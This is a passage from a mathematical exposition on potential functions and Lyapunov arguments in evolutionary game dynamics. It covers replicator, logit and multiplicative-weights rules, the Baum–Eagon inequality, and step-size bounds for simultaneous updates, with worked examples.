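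A rule clearly passes the test if people switch only to strategies with a higher payoff than their current one, because every switch then adds a gain to the sum. Examples are imitation of people with higher payoffs and Smith's rule, under which a person compares their strategy with one from a list.

The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which George Brown and John von Neumann introduced in 1950, take more work. People switch to strategies that pay more than the population average, at rates proportional to the excess. Writing [z]₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ = [Fᵢ − F̄]₊, the equation is

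ẋᵢ = kᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ kⱼ.

Someone using the best strategy may lose by switching to one that is merely above average. But multiplying the rate of change of each strategy's share by Fᵢ and summing gives Σᵢ kᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) = Σᵢ kᵢ², so the gains outweigh the losses unless the sum is zero. That happens only when no strategy has an above-average payoff, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. The only rest points of these dynamics are therefore Nash equilibria, which is not true of the replicator dynamics.

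Under the best response dynamics, people who revise their choice move to a strategy with the highest payoff. If several strategies tie for the highest payoff, they may choose any of them, so the population can move in more than one direction from the same state. In the A/B game at x = 1/3, for example, both strategies have payoff 2/3, so the sum Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ is zero, but the population can still start to move. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, therefore use a version of positive correlation that allows for multiple directions of motion.

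| Rule | What people switch to | Rate at which the potential rises | A/B game at the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | The strategy of a better-paid person they meet | Σᵢ xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)² | 0.0625 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Any strategy that pays more than the average | Σᵢ [Fᵢ − F̄]₊² | 0.0625 |
| Smith | Any strategy that pays more than their own | Σᵢⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊² | 0.125 |
| Best response | A strategy with the highest payoff | maxᵢ Fᵢ − F̄ | 0.25 |

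The last column does not rank the rules by speed, because the unit of time in each equation is arbitrary.

Jensen's inequality is needed only for the first row, and even there the sum of squares over pairs can replace it. Mixing two positively correlated rules also gives a positively correlated rule, because the sums for the people following each rule add. Jeng and Martins give the example of the replicator rule with 1 percent of Smith's rule mixed in, which behaves almost like pure imitation but lets unused strategies reappear.

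Positive correlation does not require better strategies to grow faster. In *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) study people who mostly compare their strategy with similar ones. Suppose most commuters drive, a few take a red bus that is better than driving, and a few take a blue bus that is better still. If bus riders mainly compare buses, the red bus can lose riders even though its payoff is above average. This violates the usual monotonicity conditions for imitation. The potential still rises, because everyone who switches does so for a higher payoff.

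Without a potential, positive correlation guarantees much less. Stable games share many properties with games whose potential is concave, but they need not have a potential. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a positively correlated rule that fails to converge in a stable game, and they have to build a separate Lyapunov function for each rule they study.

Martins, Certório and Hankins (2024) prove a result in the other direction in *Counterclockwise Dissipativity, Potential Games and Evolutionary Nash Equilibrium Learning*. Their condition amounts to requiring that the accumulated gain from switching, the integral over time of Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ, has an upper limit over all possible paths. A game with continuous payoffs meets this condition if and only if it is a potential game. In a potential game, the accumulated gain equals the change in f, which cannot exceed the difference between its highest and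 lowest values. In any other game, some closed loop of states yields a positive total gain, so repeating the loop makes the accumulated gain grow without limit.

### The replicator dynamics as steepest ascent

Among all the rules that climb the potential, the replicator dynamics climb it by the steepest route if we measure distances between population states in a particular way. Sandholm credits the result to Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund, who used a geometry developed by Siavash Shahshahani. The squared length of a small change z in the population state is

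Σᵢ zᵢ²/xᵢ

instead of the usual Σᵢ zᵢ². A change of one percentage point is therefore about seven times as long for a strategy with a share of 1 percent as for one with a share of 50 percent.

The steepest direction maximises the rise Σᵢ zᵢFᵢ over all changes z of a given length whose components sum to zero. The maximising zᵢ is proportional to xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), which is the right side of the replicator equation. The squared speed of the population in this geometry is Σᵢ xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)², which is both the variance of payoffs and the rate at which the potential rises.

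With two strategies, there is only one uphill direction, so the choice of geometry affects only the speed. With three, it also affects the path. Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the payoffs are 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary steepest ascent would move people from the first strategy to the third and leave the second unchanged. Under the replicator dynamics, the shares change at rates of −0.3, 0.16 and 0.14. The second strategy grows fastest, although the third has twice the payoff, because imitation favours strategies that many people already use.

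### Weighted and ordinal potentials

The identity survives almost unchanged for a weighted potential. If wᵢ is the weight on player i's gains, that player's variance enters with the same factor:

dΦ/dt = Σᵢ wᵢVarᵢ.

The sum is still never negative, and it is zero at the same states as before.

The argument can fail for an ordinal potential, which matches the players' gains only in sign. Suppose player 1 chooses between T and B, player 2 chooses between L and R, and their payoffs are as follows.

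| Outcome | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff, also the ordinal potential φ | Exact potential P |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, L | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B, L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T, R | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| B, R | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The function φ is player 2's payoff, so its changes equal player 2's gains. When player 1 switches actions, φ changes in the same direction as player 1's payoff, because both are higher for T against L and for B against R.

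Now suppose both players choose each strategy with probability 1/2. Player 1 expects 5 from T and 0.5 from B, so the probability of T grows at the rate 0.5 × (5 − 2.75) = 1.125. Player 2 expects 0.5 from either strategy, so player 2's probabilities stay constant. The expected value of the ordinal potential φ is −1.75 if player 1 plays T and 2.75 if player 1 plays B, so it changes at the rate 1.125 × (−1.75 − 2.75), or about −5.06.

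Player 1's payoff differences have the same signs as the differences in φ against each pure strategy of player 2, but against a mixture their sizes matter too. Choosing T raises player 1's payoff by 10 against L and lowers it by 1 against R, while it raises φ by 1 against L and lowers it by 10 against R.

Bournez and Cohen make a general claim that conflicts with this example. They study an algorithm in which, at each step, one randomly chosen player slightly increases the probability of the strategy just played, with a larger increase if that strategy's cost was low. For very small steps, the algorithm follows the replicator dynamics. They state that every ordinal potential game has a Lyapunov function under these dynamics, and their proof uses the expected ordinal potential. The proof assumes that, by definition, a player's payoff differences and the differences in the expected potential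 have the same sign against mixed opponents, but the definition guarantees this only against opponents who play pure strategies.

The example refutes this step but does not rule out a Lyapunov function. The game also has an exact potential (last column of the table), whose expected value rises at a rate of 5.06 while that of φ falls at the same rate. But the proof does not supply a Lyapunov function for ordinal potential games in general. This gap affects their results for games in which tasks choose machines that process them in order of length, since they include these games through an ordinal potential. Their proof for exact potentials is sound because it uses the squared payoff differences.

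### Noisy choice and the entropy term

People who sometimes choose a worse strategy by mistake, or to try something new, can lower the potential. The standard model is logit choice, in which a person who revises their strategy chooses i with probability

Lᵢ(x) = exp(Fᵢ/η) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/η).

The noise level is η > 0. When η is close to zero, people almost always choose the best strategy, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. The logit dynamics are ẋᵢ = Lᵢ(x) − xᵢ.

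In the A/B game with η = 1 and 90 percent of the population on A, strategy A has a payoff of 1.8 and B has a payoff of 0.1, but only about 84.6 percent of those who revise choose A. The share on A therefore shrinks, so positive correlation fails and the potential falls at a rate of about 0.093.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, provide the idea behind the repair. They consider people who choose the best strategy after random shocks have disturbed their payoffs. For a wide class of shocks, the resulting choice probabilities are the same as if each person picked the mixed strategy y that maximises Σᵢ yᵢFᵢ − V(y), where V is a convex cost that is larger when y is closer to a pure strategy. For logit choice, V(y) = η Σᵢ yᵢ ln yᵢ. Subtracting this cost from the potential gives the corrected function

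f̃(x) = f(x) − η Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ.

The added term is η times the entropy of the population state, which is zero when everyone uses the same strategy and largest when all shares are equal.

To see that f̃ rises, note that the formula for Lᵢ makes Fᵢ equal to η ln Lᵢ plus a term that is the same for every strategy. Common terms drop out because the growth rates sum to zero, and

df̃/dt = η Σᵢ (Lᵢ − xᵢ)(ln Lᵢ − ln xᵢ).

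The logarithm is increasing, so the two factors in each product have the same sign. The sum is zero only when Lᵢ = xᵢ for every strategy, meaning the population is at rest. The sum also equals η times the sum of two relative entropies, of L from x and of x from L. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and Jensen's inequality for the logarithm is the usual way to prove that it is never negative.

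In the example with 90 percent on A, f̃ rises at about 0.027 while f falls. Hofbauer and Sandholm call the underlying condition virtual positive correlation because it replaces each payoff Fᵢ with a virtual payoff, which is Fᵢ minus the derivative of the cost. *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) states that logit dynamics in potential games have a strict Lyapunov function at every noise level. The corrected function f̃ also helps describe large but finite populations, where chance can carry the state away from a rest point. In *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015), the minimal cost of such an excursion, which determines how rare it is, equals the fall in f̃ divided by the noise level η.

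Because of the entropy term, the aggregate payoff can fall while f̃ rises. With η = 1, a population that starts with everyone on A settles with about 80.4 percent on A. Its average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.33, while f̃ rises from 1 to about 1.16. The entropy term lies between 0 and η ln n, where n is the number of strategies, so the potential can never fall more than η ln n below its starting value. This limit shrinks as the noise η decreases.

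### Anticipated payoffs

In the logit dynamics, people respond imperfectly to the current payoffs. Jeng and Martins study the opposite case, in which people respond correctly but to payoffs that include a forecast. Let q be a smoothed record of the population state that follows it with a delay, q̇ = λ(x − q). People then respond to

p = F(x) + k(F(x) − F(q)),

where λ and k are positive numbers. If a strategy's payoff has been rising, p exaggerates the rise. When the state changes slowly, p is approximately the payoff that the strategy will have after a further time k/λ.

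A positively correlated rule now makes Σᵢ ẋᵢpᵢ positive, but the potential changes at the rate Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ, which may be negative. In the earlier example of two roads, the first road's delay equals its share of drivers, and the second's equals twice its share. Suppose 60 percent of drivers use the first road, but the smoothed record still has them evenly split. The actual delays are 0.6 and 0.8. With k = 1, the first road's delay is counted as 0.7 because its traffic has grown, and the second's as 0.6 because its traffic has shrunk. Drivers therefore move from the first road to the second, even though the first is faster, and the potential falls.

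The corrected function of Jeng and Martins subtracts a penalty for the gap between x and q. When the potential f is strictly concave, its tangent plane at q lies above its graph everywhere else. The height of the plane above the graph at x is

B(x, q) = f(q) + Σᵢ Fᵢ(q)(xᵢ − qᵢ) − f(x).

This is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that a concave or convex function generates from its own tangents. It is never negative, for the same reason that Jensen's inequality holds, and it is zero only when x = q. Along every path,

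d/dt [f(x) − kB(x, q)] = Σᵢ ẋᵢpᵢ + kλD,

where D is the downward curvature of f at q in the direction x − q, multiplied by the squared distance between them. Neither term on the right can be negative.

On the two roads, B is 1.5 times the squared difference between x and q in the share on the first road, or 0.015. Under Smith's rule with λ = 1, the potential falls at a rate of 0.012, but kB falls at 0.048 because the record is catching up, so the corrected function rises at 0.036. If the record is accurate at the start, B starts at zero and the potential never drops below its initial value, although it may fall after rising.

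This Lyapunov function works for every positively correlated learning rule because it does not depend on the rule, whereas the entropy term comes from one particular way of making mistakes. Jeng and Martins also simulate drivers who choose among three routes and all start on the same one, where the delay is 20, compared with 5 and 4 on the others. Without anticipation, the drivers disperse abruptly and reach equilibrium in a fraction of a unit of time. With k = λ = 1, they leave gradually because the other routes become less attractive as soon as traffic on them starts to grow.

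## Simultaneous updates in discrete steps

The previous section's argument requires continuous time. But programs learn in rounds and many species reproduce in generations, so all players' strategies change by finite amounts at the same time. The potential can then fail to rise even though each player moves towards a better strategy.

Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2020), in *Making the Most of Potential*, give the example of a couple who want to meet. Their payoffs are those of the A/B game, with the symphony as strategy A and the beach as strategy B. If one starts at the symphony and the other at the beach, and each picks the best reply to where the other was last time, they swap places forever. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, describe the reverse case of two drivers who want to avoid each other. Both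 start on the same road, then both switch to the other road and meet again there.

For two players, we can write out exactly what goes wrong. Let Δxⱼ and Δyₖ be the changes in the two players' probabilities. The expected potential Φ changes by

Σⱼ Δxⱼ Φ(j, y) + Σₖ Δyₖ Φ(x, k) + Σⱼₖ Δxⱼ Δyₖ P(j, k).

The first two sums are what each player's change would add if the other player did not change. For the couple they are 1 and 2, because the person at the symphony would gain 1 by going to the beach and the person at the beach would gain 2 by going to the symphony. The third sum is the joint effect of both changes, here −3, which cancels the two gains. This term is negligible in continuous time but not with steps of a fixed size, so a proof that the potential rises has to bound it.

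### The Baum–Eagon inequality

Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon (1967), in *An Inequality with Applications to Statistical Estimation for Probabilistic Functions of Markov Processes*, found a rule under which the joint effect can never outweigh the separate gains. Let xᵢⱼ be the probability that player i gives to strategy j, so that each player's probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such states is called a product of simplices. Let P be a polynomial in these variables whose coefficients are all non-negative. The rule multiplies each variable by the partial derivative of P with respect to it, then rescales:

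x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ (∂P/∂xᵢⱼ) / Σₖ xᵢₖ (∂P/∂xᵢₖ).

The theorem is that if all players update simultaneously and the denominators are positive, then P(x′) > P(x) unless x′ = x.

In a common-payoff game without negative payoffs, the expected payoff is a polynomial of this kind. Its derivative with respect to xᵢⱼ is the expected payoff uᵢⱼ of strategy j against the others' current strategies, and the denominator is player i's expected payoff ūᵢ. The rule becomes the discrete-time replicator dynamics, x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼuᵢⱼ/ūᵢ, so a strategy that earns 20 percent more than the player's average becomes 20 percent more likely.

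### A proof with Jensen's inequality

A polynomial can be written as a sum of monomials, P(x) = Σₘ cₘxᵐ, where cₘ is a coefficient and xᵐ is the product of the variables xᵢⱼ, each raised to the power mᵢⱼ. In a common-payoff game there is one monomial for each outcome, cₘ is the payoff in that outcome, and xᵐ is the outcome's probability.

Let wₘ = cₘxᵐ/P(x), the share of P(x) that monomial m contributes. These shares are non-negative and sum to one. When the state changes from x to x′, each monomial grows or shrinks by its own factor, and the ratio of the new value to the old is the weighted average of those factors:

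P(x′)/P(x) = Σₘ wₘ Πᵢⱼ (x′ᵢⱼ/xᵢⱼ)^(mᵢⱼ).

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms:

ln [P(x′)/P(x)] ≥ Σₘ wₘ Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ ln(x′ᵢⱼ/xᵢⱼ).

The logarithm has turned each product into a sum, and the players' simultaneous changes now enter as separate terms.

Next, collect the terms that belong to one variable. The factor in front of ln(x′ᵢⱼ/xᵢⱼ) is Σₘ wₘmᵢⱼ. Differentiating a monomial with respect to xᵢⱼ and multiplying by xᵢⱼ again simply multiplies it by its exponent, so this factor equals xᵢⱼ(∂P/∂xᵢⱼ)/P(x). Let Nᵢ be the sum of these factors over all of player i's strategies. The definition of the update then says that each factor is Nᵢx′ᵢⱼ, and therefore

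ln [P(x′)/P(x)] ≥ Σᵢ Nᵢ Σⱼ x′ᵢⱼ ln(x′ᵢⱼ/xᵢⱼ).

The inner sum is the relative entropy of player i's new strategy with respect to the old one. By Jensen's inequality again, Σⱼ x′ᵢⱼ ln(xᵢⱼ/x′ᵢⱼ) ≤ ln Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = ln 1 = 0, so the relative entropy cannot be negative. It is zero only if the player's strategy has not changed. Hence P rises unless every player's strategy stays the same. Strategies with probability zero stay at zero, so the monomials that contain them drop out of both sides.

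In the population version of the A/B game, if half the players use each strategy, the average payoff is 2x_A² + x_B² = 0.75, and the payoffs to A and B are 1 and 0.5. The share on A then moves to 0.5 × 1/0.75 = 2/3, and the average payoff rises to 2 × 4/9 + 1/9 = 1.

| Monomial | Share of the old value | Growth factor | Logarithm of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x_A² | 2/3 | 16/9 | 0.575 |
| x_B² | 1/3 | 4/9 | −0.811 |
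| Weighted average | | 4/3 | 0.113 |

The logarithm of 4/3 is 0.288, which exceeds the bound of 0.113 from Jensen's inequality. The bound is also N times the relative entropy of (2/3, 1/3) from (1/2, 1/2), where N = 2 is the degree of the polynomial, so it equals 2 × 0.0566 = 0.113. In the next two rounds, the share on A rises to 8/9 and then 128/129, and the average payoff rises to 1.59 and then 1.97.

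The bound also applies when players move only part of the way from x to x′. If everyone moves a fraction t of the distance, each ratio x′ᵢⱼ/xᵢⱼ in the bound becomes 1 − t + t(x′ᵢⱼ/xᵢⱼ). The logarithm of this is at least t ln(x′ᵢⱼ/xᵢⱼ), again because the logarithm is concave. The logarithm of P therefore rises by at least t times the bound for the full step. Edhan and colleagues derive the property from Baum and Sell's *Growth Transformations for Functions on Manifolds* (1968).

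### Why the coefficients must be non-negative

If a coefficient were negative, some of the weights wₘ would be negative too, Jensen's inequality would not apply, and the theorem could fail. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, the delay on each road is twice its share of the drivers, and the payoff is 1.5 minus the delay. The potential is 1.5(x_A + x_B) − x_A² − x_B². With 70 percent of drivers on road A, the payoffs are 0.1 and 0.9. Both are positive, so the rule is well defined, but it cuts road A's share to 21 percent, and the potential falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

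Now add 0.5 to every payoff. Nobody's incentives change, but the relative difference between the roads shrinks, because the payoffs are now 0.6 and 1.4. The payoffs are also the derivatives of a polynomial without negative coefficients,

(x_A + x_B)² − x_A² − x_B² = 2x_Ax_B,

since 2x_B equals 2 − 2x_A whenever the shares sum to one. The update takes the drivers straight to an even split, which is the equilibrium, and the potential rises by 0.08.

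In this example, every state with both roads in use leads to the same next state. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm*, point out that the Baum–Eagon rule need not be one-to-one, which makes it hard to trace which starting states lead where. They show that adding a large enough constant to the payoffs makes the rule one-to-one.

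### The original proof and the Baum–Welch algorithm

Baum and Eagon proved the theorem without taking the logarithm of the ratio. They assumed that P is homogeneous, with every monomial of the same degree d, and began with Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by a product of sums. It gives

P(x)^(d+1) ≤ P(x′) · S^d, where S = Σₘ cₘxᵐ Πᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ/x′ᵢⱼ)^(mᵢⱼ/d).

They then replaced each product in S with the corresponding arithmetic mean, which is at least as large as the geometric mean. Substituting the definition of x′ and applying Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions shows that S is at most P(x), and dividing by P(x)^d gives P(x) ≤ P(x′).

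The inequality between the two means is Jensen's inequality for the logarithm, so both proofs rely on Jensen's inequality. The version above also gives a lower bound on the increase, and it does not require the polynomial to be homogeneous. Baum and Sell had already extended the theorem to polynomials with monomials of different degrees. Palaiopanos and colleagues handle such polynomials by multiplying the lower-degree monomials by powers of a dummy variable that always equals one.

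Baum and Eagon wanted the inequality for statistics. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only signals. The probability of the observed signals is a sum over all possible hidden paths, so it is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients in the unknown probabilities. The Baum–Welch algorithm, a case of the expectation–maximisation algorithm of Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), re-estimates those probabilities with the Baum–Eagon rule, so each round makes the observations more likely. Palaiopanos and colleagues noticed that multiplicative weights applies the Baum–Eagon rule to a different polynomial.

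### Linear multiplicative weights

Linear multiplicative weights multiplies each probability by one plus the step size times the payoff:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ (1 + ηᵢuᵢⱼ)/(1 + ηᵢūᵢ).

Each player i may have a different step size ηᵢ, as long as the factors stay positive. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the update by ηᵢ gives the discrete replicator rule with 1/ηᵢ added to every payoff, so a smaller step size means a larger added term. *A Unified Perspective of Evolutionary Game Dynamics Using Generalized Growth Transforms* (Chatterjee and Chakrabartty, 2018) calls such a term a constant baseline payoff.

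To apply the Baum–Eagon inequality, Palaiopanos and colleagues look for a polynomial that has the right derivatives and differs from the potential only by a constant. Start with players who all receive the same payoff P. Adding the terms

Σᵢ (1/ηᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

to the expected payoff raises the derivative with respect to xᵢⱼ by 1/ηᵢ, as required. Yet the added terms never change in value, because each player's probabilities always sum to one.

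Congestion games need a further constant because players choose sets of resources, such as roads, and incur costs, so the payoffs and the coefficients are negative. The constant is L times the product over all players of their sums Σⱼ xᵢⱼ. This product also always equals one, and when multiplied out it contains the monomial of every outcome exactly once. Adding the constant therefore raises the coefficient of every outcome, and every derivative, by L. Palaiopanos and colleagues offset the increase in the derivatives by reducing each 1/ηᵢ by L. If all players share the same cost and L is the highest possible cost, every coefficient is non-negative as long as the factors 1 + ηᵢuᵢⱼ stay positive.

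In the two-player A/B game with both players at 1/2 and a step size of 1, the update multiplies each player's weight on A by 2 and on B by 1.5. After normalization, each player's probability of A is 4/7, and the expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.837. A smaller step size would make both changes smaller.

### When the players' payoffs differ

Palaiopanos and colleagues state that the potential rises in every congestion game, whatever the step sizes, as long as the factors stay positive. Their proof does not show this when the players have different costs. The coefficient of an outcome depends on the potential at that outcome, which can be much larger than any single player's cost. A constant that offsets the costs may therefore be too small to offset the potential.

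Suppose four drivers choose between two roads. A driver who is alone on a road has a cost of almost 0, and drivers who share a road each have a cost of 1. No cost exceeds 1, so a step size of 0.99 keeps every factor positive. If each driver takes the first road with probability 0.6, the expected costs are 0.936 on the first road and 0.784 on the second. The update moves the probability to 0.33. The expected potential, with costs as negative payoffs, falls from −2.155 to −2.214. In later rounds the drivers overshoot further, until the probability swings between about 0.11 and 0.89.

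Smaller steps repair the argument. In any potential game, player i's payoff is the potential plus a part gᵢ that depends only on the other players' choices. Add a constant to the potential so that its lowest value is zero, and adjust gᵢ to match. During a single round the expected value ḡᵢ is just a number, since the others' current strategies determine it. For that round we can use the polynomial

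Σᵢ (1/ηᵢ + ḡᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ + Φ(x).

The polynomial's derivatives are 1/ηᵢ + uᵢⱼ, which reproduces linear multiplicative weights. Its coefficients are non-negative if 1 + ηᵢgᵢ is non-negative for all strategies of the other players. The polynomial changes each round but always differs from Φ by a constant, so Φ rises every round. Panageas and colleagues describe a similar method for potentials that are ratios of polynomials, where the polynomial also depends on the current state.

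For the four drivers, the condition allows step sizes up to 0.5. At 0.5, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.57 and the potential rises to −2.139. In a common-payoff game, gᵢ is constant, and the condition only requires the factors to stay nonnegative, as in the original theorem.

The proof with Jensen's inequality also shows how much the potential must rise. Since ln z is at most z − 1, the bound on the logarithm becomes

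Φ(x′) − Φ(x) ≥ Σᵢ (1/ηᵢ + ūᵢ) R(x′ᵢ, xᵢ),

where R(x′ᵢ, xᵢ) is the relative entropy of player i's new strategy from the old one. For small steps, R is about ηᵢ²/2 times the variance of the player's payoffs. The guaranteed rise is then about half of Σᵢ ηᵢVarᵢ, and the actual rise is close to the whole of it, in agreement with the variance identity for continuous time.

Each player who updates contributes a separate term to this bound, and a player whose strategy does not change contributes zero. The potential therefore rises whichever players update in a given round. Palaiopanos and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that any order of updating works, provided that some player who could do better eventually updates. They also cover weighted potentials, where a weight on a player's gains acts like a change in that player's step size.

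A rising potential leads play towards the rest points, some of which are not Nash equilibria. Palaiopanos and colleagues rule out convergence to those points when the rest points are isolated and every strategy starts with a positive probability. Suppose that play converged to a state where some unused strategy would pay more than the player's average. Near that state, the strategy's factor would be larger than the average factor, so its probability would grow in every round and could not shrink to zero. This argument does not use the polynomial, but the proof that play converges does, so the result holds for step sizes that satisfy the condition above.

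Edhan and colleagues state convergence to a Nash equilibrium for all potential games. They give a full proof for common payoffs, using the polynomial Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ + ηΦ(x), and treat the general case as a minor modification because gᵢ does not depend on player i's own choice. But gᵢ still affects the size of player i's steps, so the four drivers are a counterexample here too. The exponential version of multiplicative weights can cycle or become chaotic at large step sizes even with two players.

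### Selection from one generation to the next

The discrete replicator rule with common payoffs also describes natural selection. In 1967, Baum and Eagon applied their theorem to G. R. Blakley's model of a population with distinct generations and concluded that the population's growth rate never falls. Edhan and colleagues develop the connection with games.

In a haploid species, each individual carries one copy of every gene. Edhan and colleagues treat each position in the genome as a player and the variants that can occupy it as that player's strategies. Every player receives the same payoff, the fitness of the whole organism. If variants at different positions combine at random, each genotype's frequency is the product of its variants' frequencies, as in a game where players choose their strategies independently. Mean fitness is then a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. Selection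 multiplies each variant's frequency by its average fitness and divides by mean fitness. This is the Baum–Eagon rule, so mean fitness never falls from one generation to the next.

Edhan and colleagues extend this claim to populations in which certain variants tend to occur together, but it does not always hold there. Suppose half the population has variant A at both of two positions, with a fitness of 2, and the other half has B at both, with a fitness of 1, so the mean fitness is 1.5. Organisms with one A and one B have a fitness of 0. Selection raises the frequency of A to 2/3, but if reproduction then shuffles the variants at random, many offspring inherit mismatched pairs and the mean fitness falls to 2 × 4/9 + 1 × 1/9 = 1.

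Diploid organisms carry two copies of each gene, as in the second case of Fisher's theorem. For a single gene, the derivative of mean fitness with respect to a variant's frequency is twice that variant's average fitness, and the factor of 2 cancels when the frequencies are rescaled. Selection on one gene therefore follows the Baum–Eagon rule, and a population may settle on a mixture of variants. With several genes, the update no longer has the Baum–Eagon form because the tendency of variants to occur together adds a correction. Mean fitness can then fall for long stretches, and some populations cycle.

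## Step size and overshooting

The proof for linear multiplicative weights does not apply to the exponential version, which does not have the Baum–Eagon form. A different use of Jensen's inequality shows that the exponential version raises the potential at any step size when players update one at a time. When all players update together, the potential can fall unless the steps are small enough.

### One player against fixed opponents

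In each round of the exponential rule, a player with expected payoffs uⱼ changes every probability xⱼ to

x′ⱼ = xⱼ exp(ηuⱼ)/Z, where Z = Σₖ xₖ exp(ηuₖ).

Suppose the other players keep their strategies, so the payoffs uⱼ stay the same. Let ū and ū′ be the player's average payoff before and after the update. The exponential function is convex, so Z ≥ exp(ηū) by Jensen's inequality, and therefore ln Z ≥ ηū.

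Taking logarithms of the update gives ln(x′ⱼ/xⱼ) = ηuⱼ − ln Z. If we average this over the new probabilities, the left side becomes the relative entropy of the new strategy from the old one:

R(x′, x) = ηū′ − ln Z ≤ ηū′ − ηū.

The player's gain is therefore at least the relative entropy divided by the step size:

ū′ − ū ≥ R(x′, x)/η.

If we average over the old probabilities instead, we get R(x, x′) = ln Z − ηū, which is exactly the amount that Jensen's inequality discards. Adding it back turns the bound into an equation, which Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, use as the first step of their analysis:

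ū′ − ū = [R(x′, x) + R(x, x′)]/η.

In the A/B game, suppose both players choose A with probability 1/2 and one of them updates with a step size of 1. That player's probability of A rises to 0.622, and the expected payoff rises by 0.0612. The two relative entropies, 0.0303 and 0.0309, add up to this gain, so the bound from Jensen's inequality is about half of it.

In a potential game, this gain is also the rise in the potential, so players who take turns never lower the potential, however large η is. A very large step amounts to switching to the best reply. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for follow the regularised leader, a family of rules under which a player maximises the total payoff from all past rounds minus a penalty for concentrating on a few strategies. Exponential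 multiplicative weights is the member of the family whose penalty comes from entropy.

### When all players move

In the earlier example of two drivers who want to avoid each other, Palaiopanos and colleagues set the delay on each road to half the number of drivers on it, so a driver's delay is 1/2 alone and 1 when sharing. The potential is −1 if the drivers take different roads and −1.5 if they take the same one. If their probabilities of taking the first road change by Δx and Δy, the expected potential changes by the gain from each change alone plus a joint effect of −ΔxΔy.

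Suppose both drivers start with a probability of 0.6 of taking the first road, and η = 10. The first road has an expected delay of 0.8 and the second 0.7, so both drivers cut their probability of taking the first road to 0.356. Each change on its own would raise the potential by 0.024, but the two together also have a joint effect of −0.060, so the potential falls from −1.260 to −1.271. Jensen's inequality guarantees the separate gains but does not bound the joint effect.

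To control it, let dᵢ be the total probability that player i moves from some strategies to others. Let D be the most that one player's switch can ever change another player's gain from switching. Player i's move was worth a certain amount when the others stood still. If player k also moves, this amount changes by at most D·dᵢdₖ. Adding this up over all pairs of players, and using dᵢdₖ ≤ (dᵢ² + dₖ²)/2, we find that the joint effects can lower the potential by at most

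(D/2)(N − 1) Σᵢ dᵢ².

The separate gains are also at least a multiple of the same sum. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a relative entropy is at least 2dᵢ². Each player's gain contains two relative entropies, so it is at least 4dᵢ²/η. The gains outweigh the joint effects, and the potential cannot fall, if

η ≤ 8/(D(N − 1)).

If a player can never gain more than C by switching, then D is at most 2C, and a step size of 4/(C(N − 1)) is safe. This step size shrinks as the number of players or the payoff range grows. Players may use different step sizes if each one satisfies the condition.

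For the two drivers, D = 1 and the condition is η ≤ 8. A larger step size makes their shared equilibrium at 1/2 unstable, so for this game the condition cannot be relaxed. The same is true for N drivers on two identical roads if each extra driver adds a fixed delay.

### Published bounds

Cen and colleagues study a version of exponential multiplicative weights that adds a small entropy bonus to each player's payoff. Without the bonus, and with payoffs between 0 and 1, their result is that the potential cannot fall if

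1/η ≥ min(√N, 2Φmax),

where the potential lies between 0 and Φmax.

The √N comes from treating all of a player's opponents together. The players randomise independently, so their relative entropies add. If each of N opponents moves a probability d, Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance between their old and new joint distributions to roughly d√N, whereas adding up their effects one by one gives a total proportional to Nd. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and the largest possible D (2), this gives a larger safe step than the pairwise argument once there are at least 18 players.

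The limit that depends on Φmax comes from comparing the probabilities of whole outcomes. Let rᵢ be the factor by which player i's probability of playing their part in some outcome changes. The outcome's probability changes by the product of these factors, whereas adding the players' separate changes would give 1 + Σᵢ(rᵢ − 1). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so we can write the difference as

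[Πᵢrᵢ − 1 − ln Πᵢrᵢ] − Σᵢ [rᵢ − 1 − ln rᵢ].

Every bracket is non-negative because ln z ≤ z − 1, so only the second part can lower the potential. Its average over the old probabilities is Σᵢ R(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), so the joint effect is at least −Φmax times this sum. The separate gains outweigh any such loss whenever η ≤ 1/Φmax. The condition of Cen and colleagues has an extra factor of 2 because they bound both parts in absolute value.

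This condition does not include the number of players. If 100 players share a common payoff between 0 and 1, a step size of 1 is safe, while the √N condition allows 0.1 and the pairwise condition, with D = 2, allows about 0.04.

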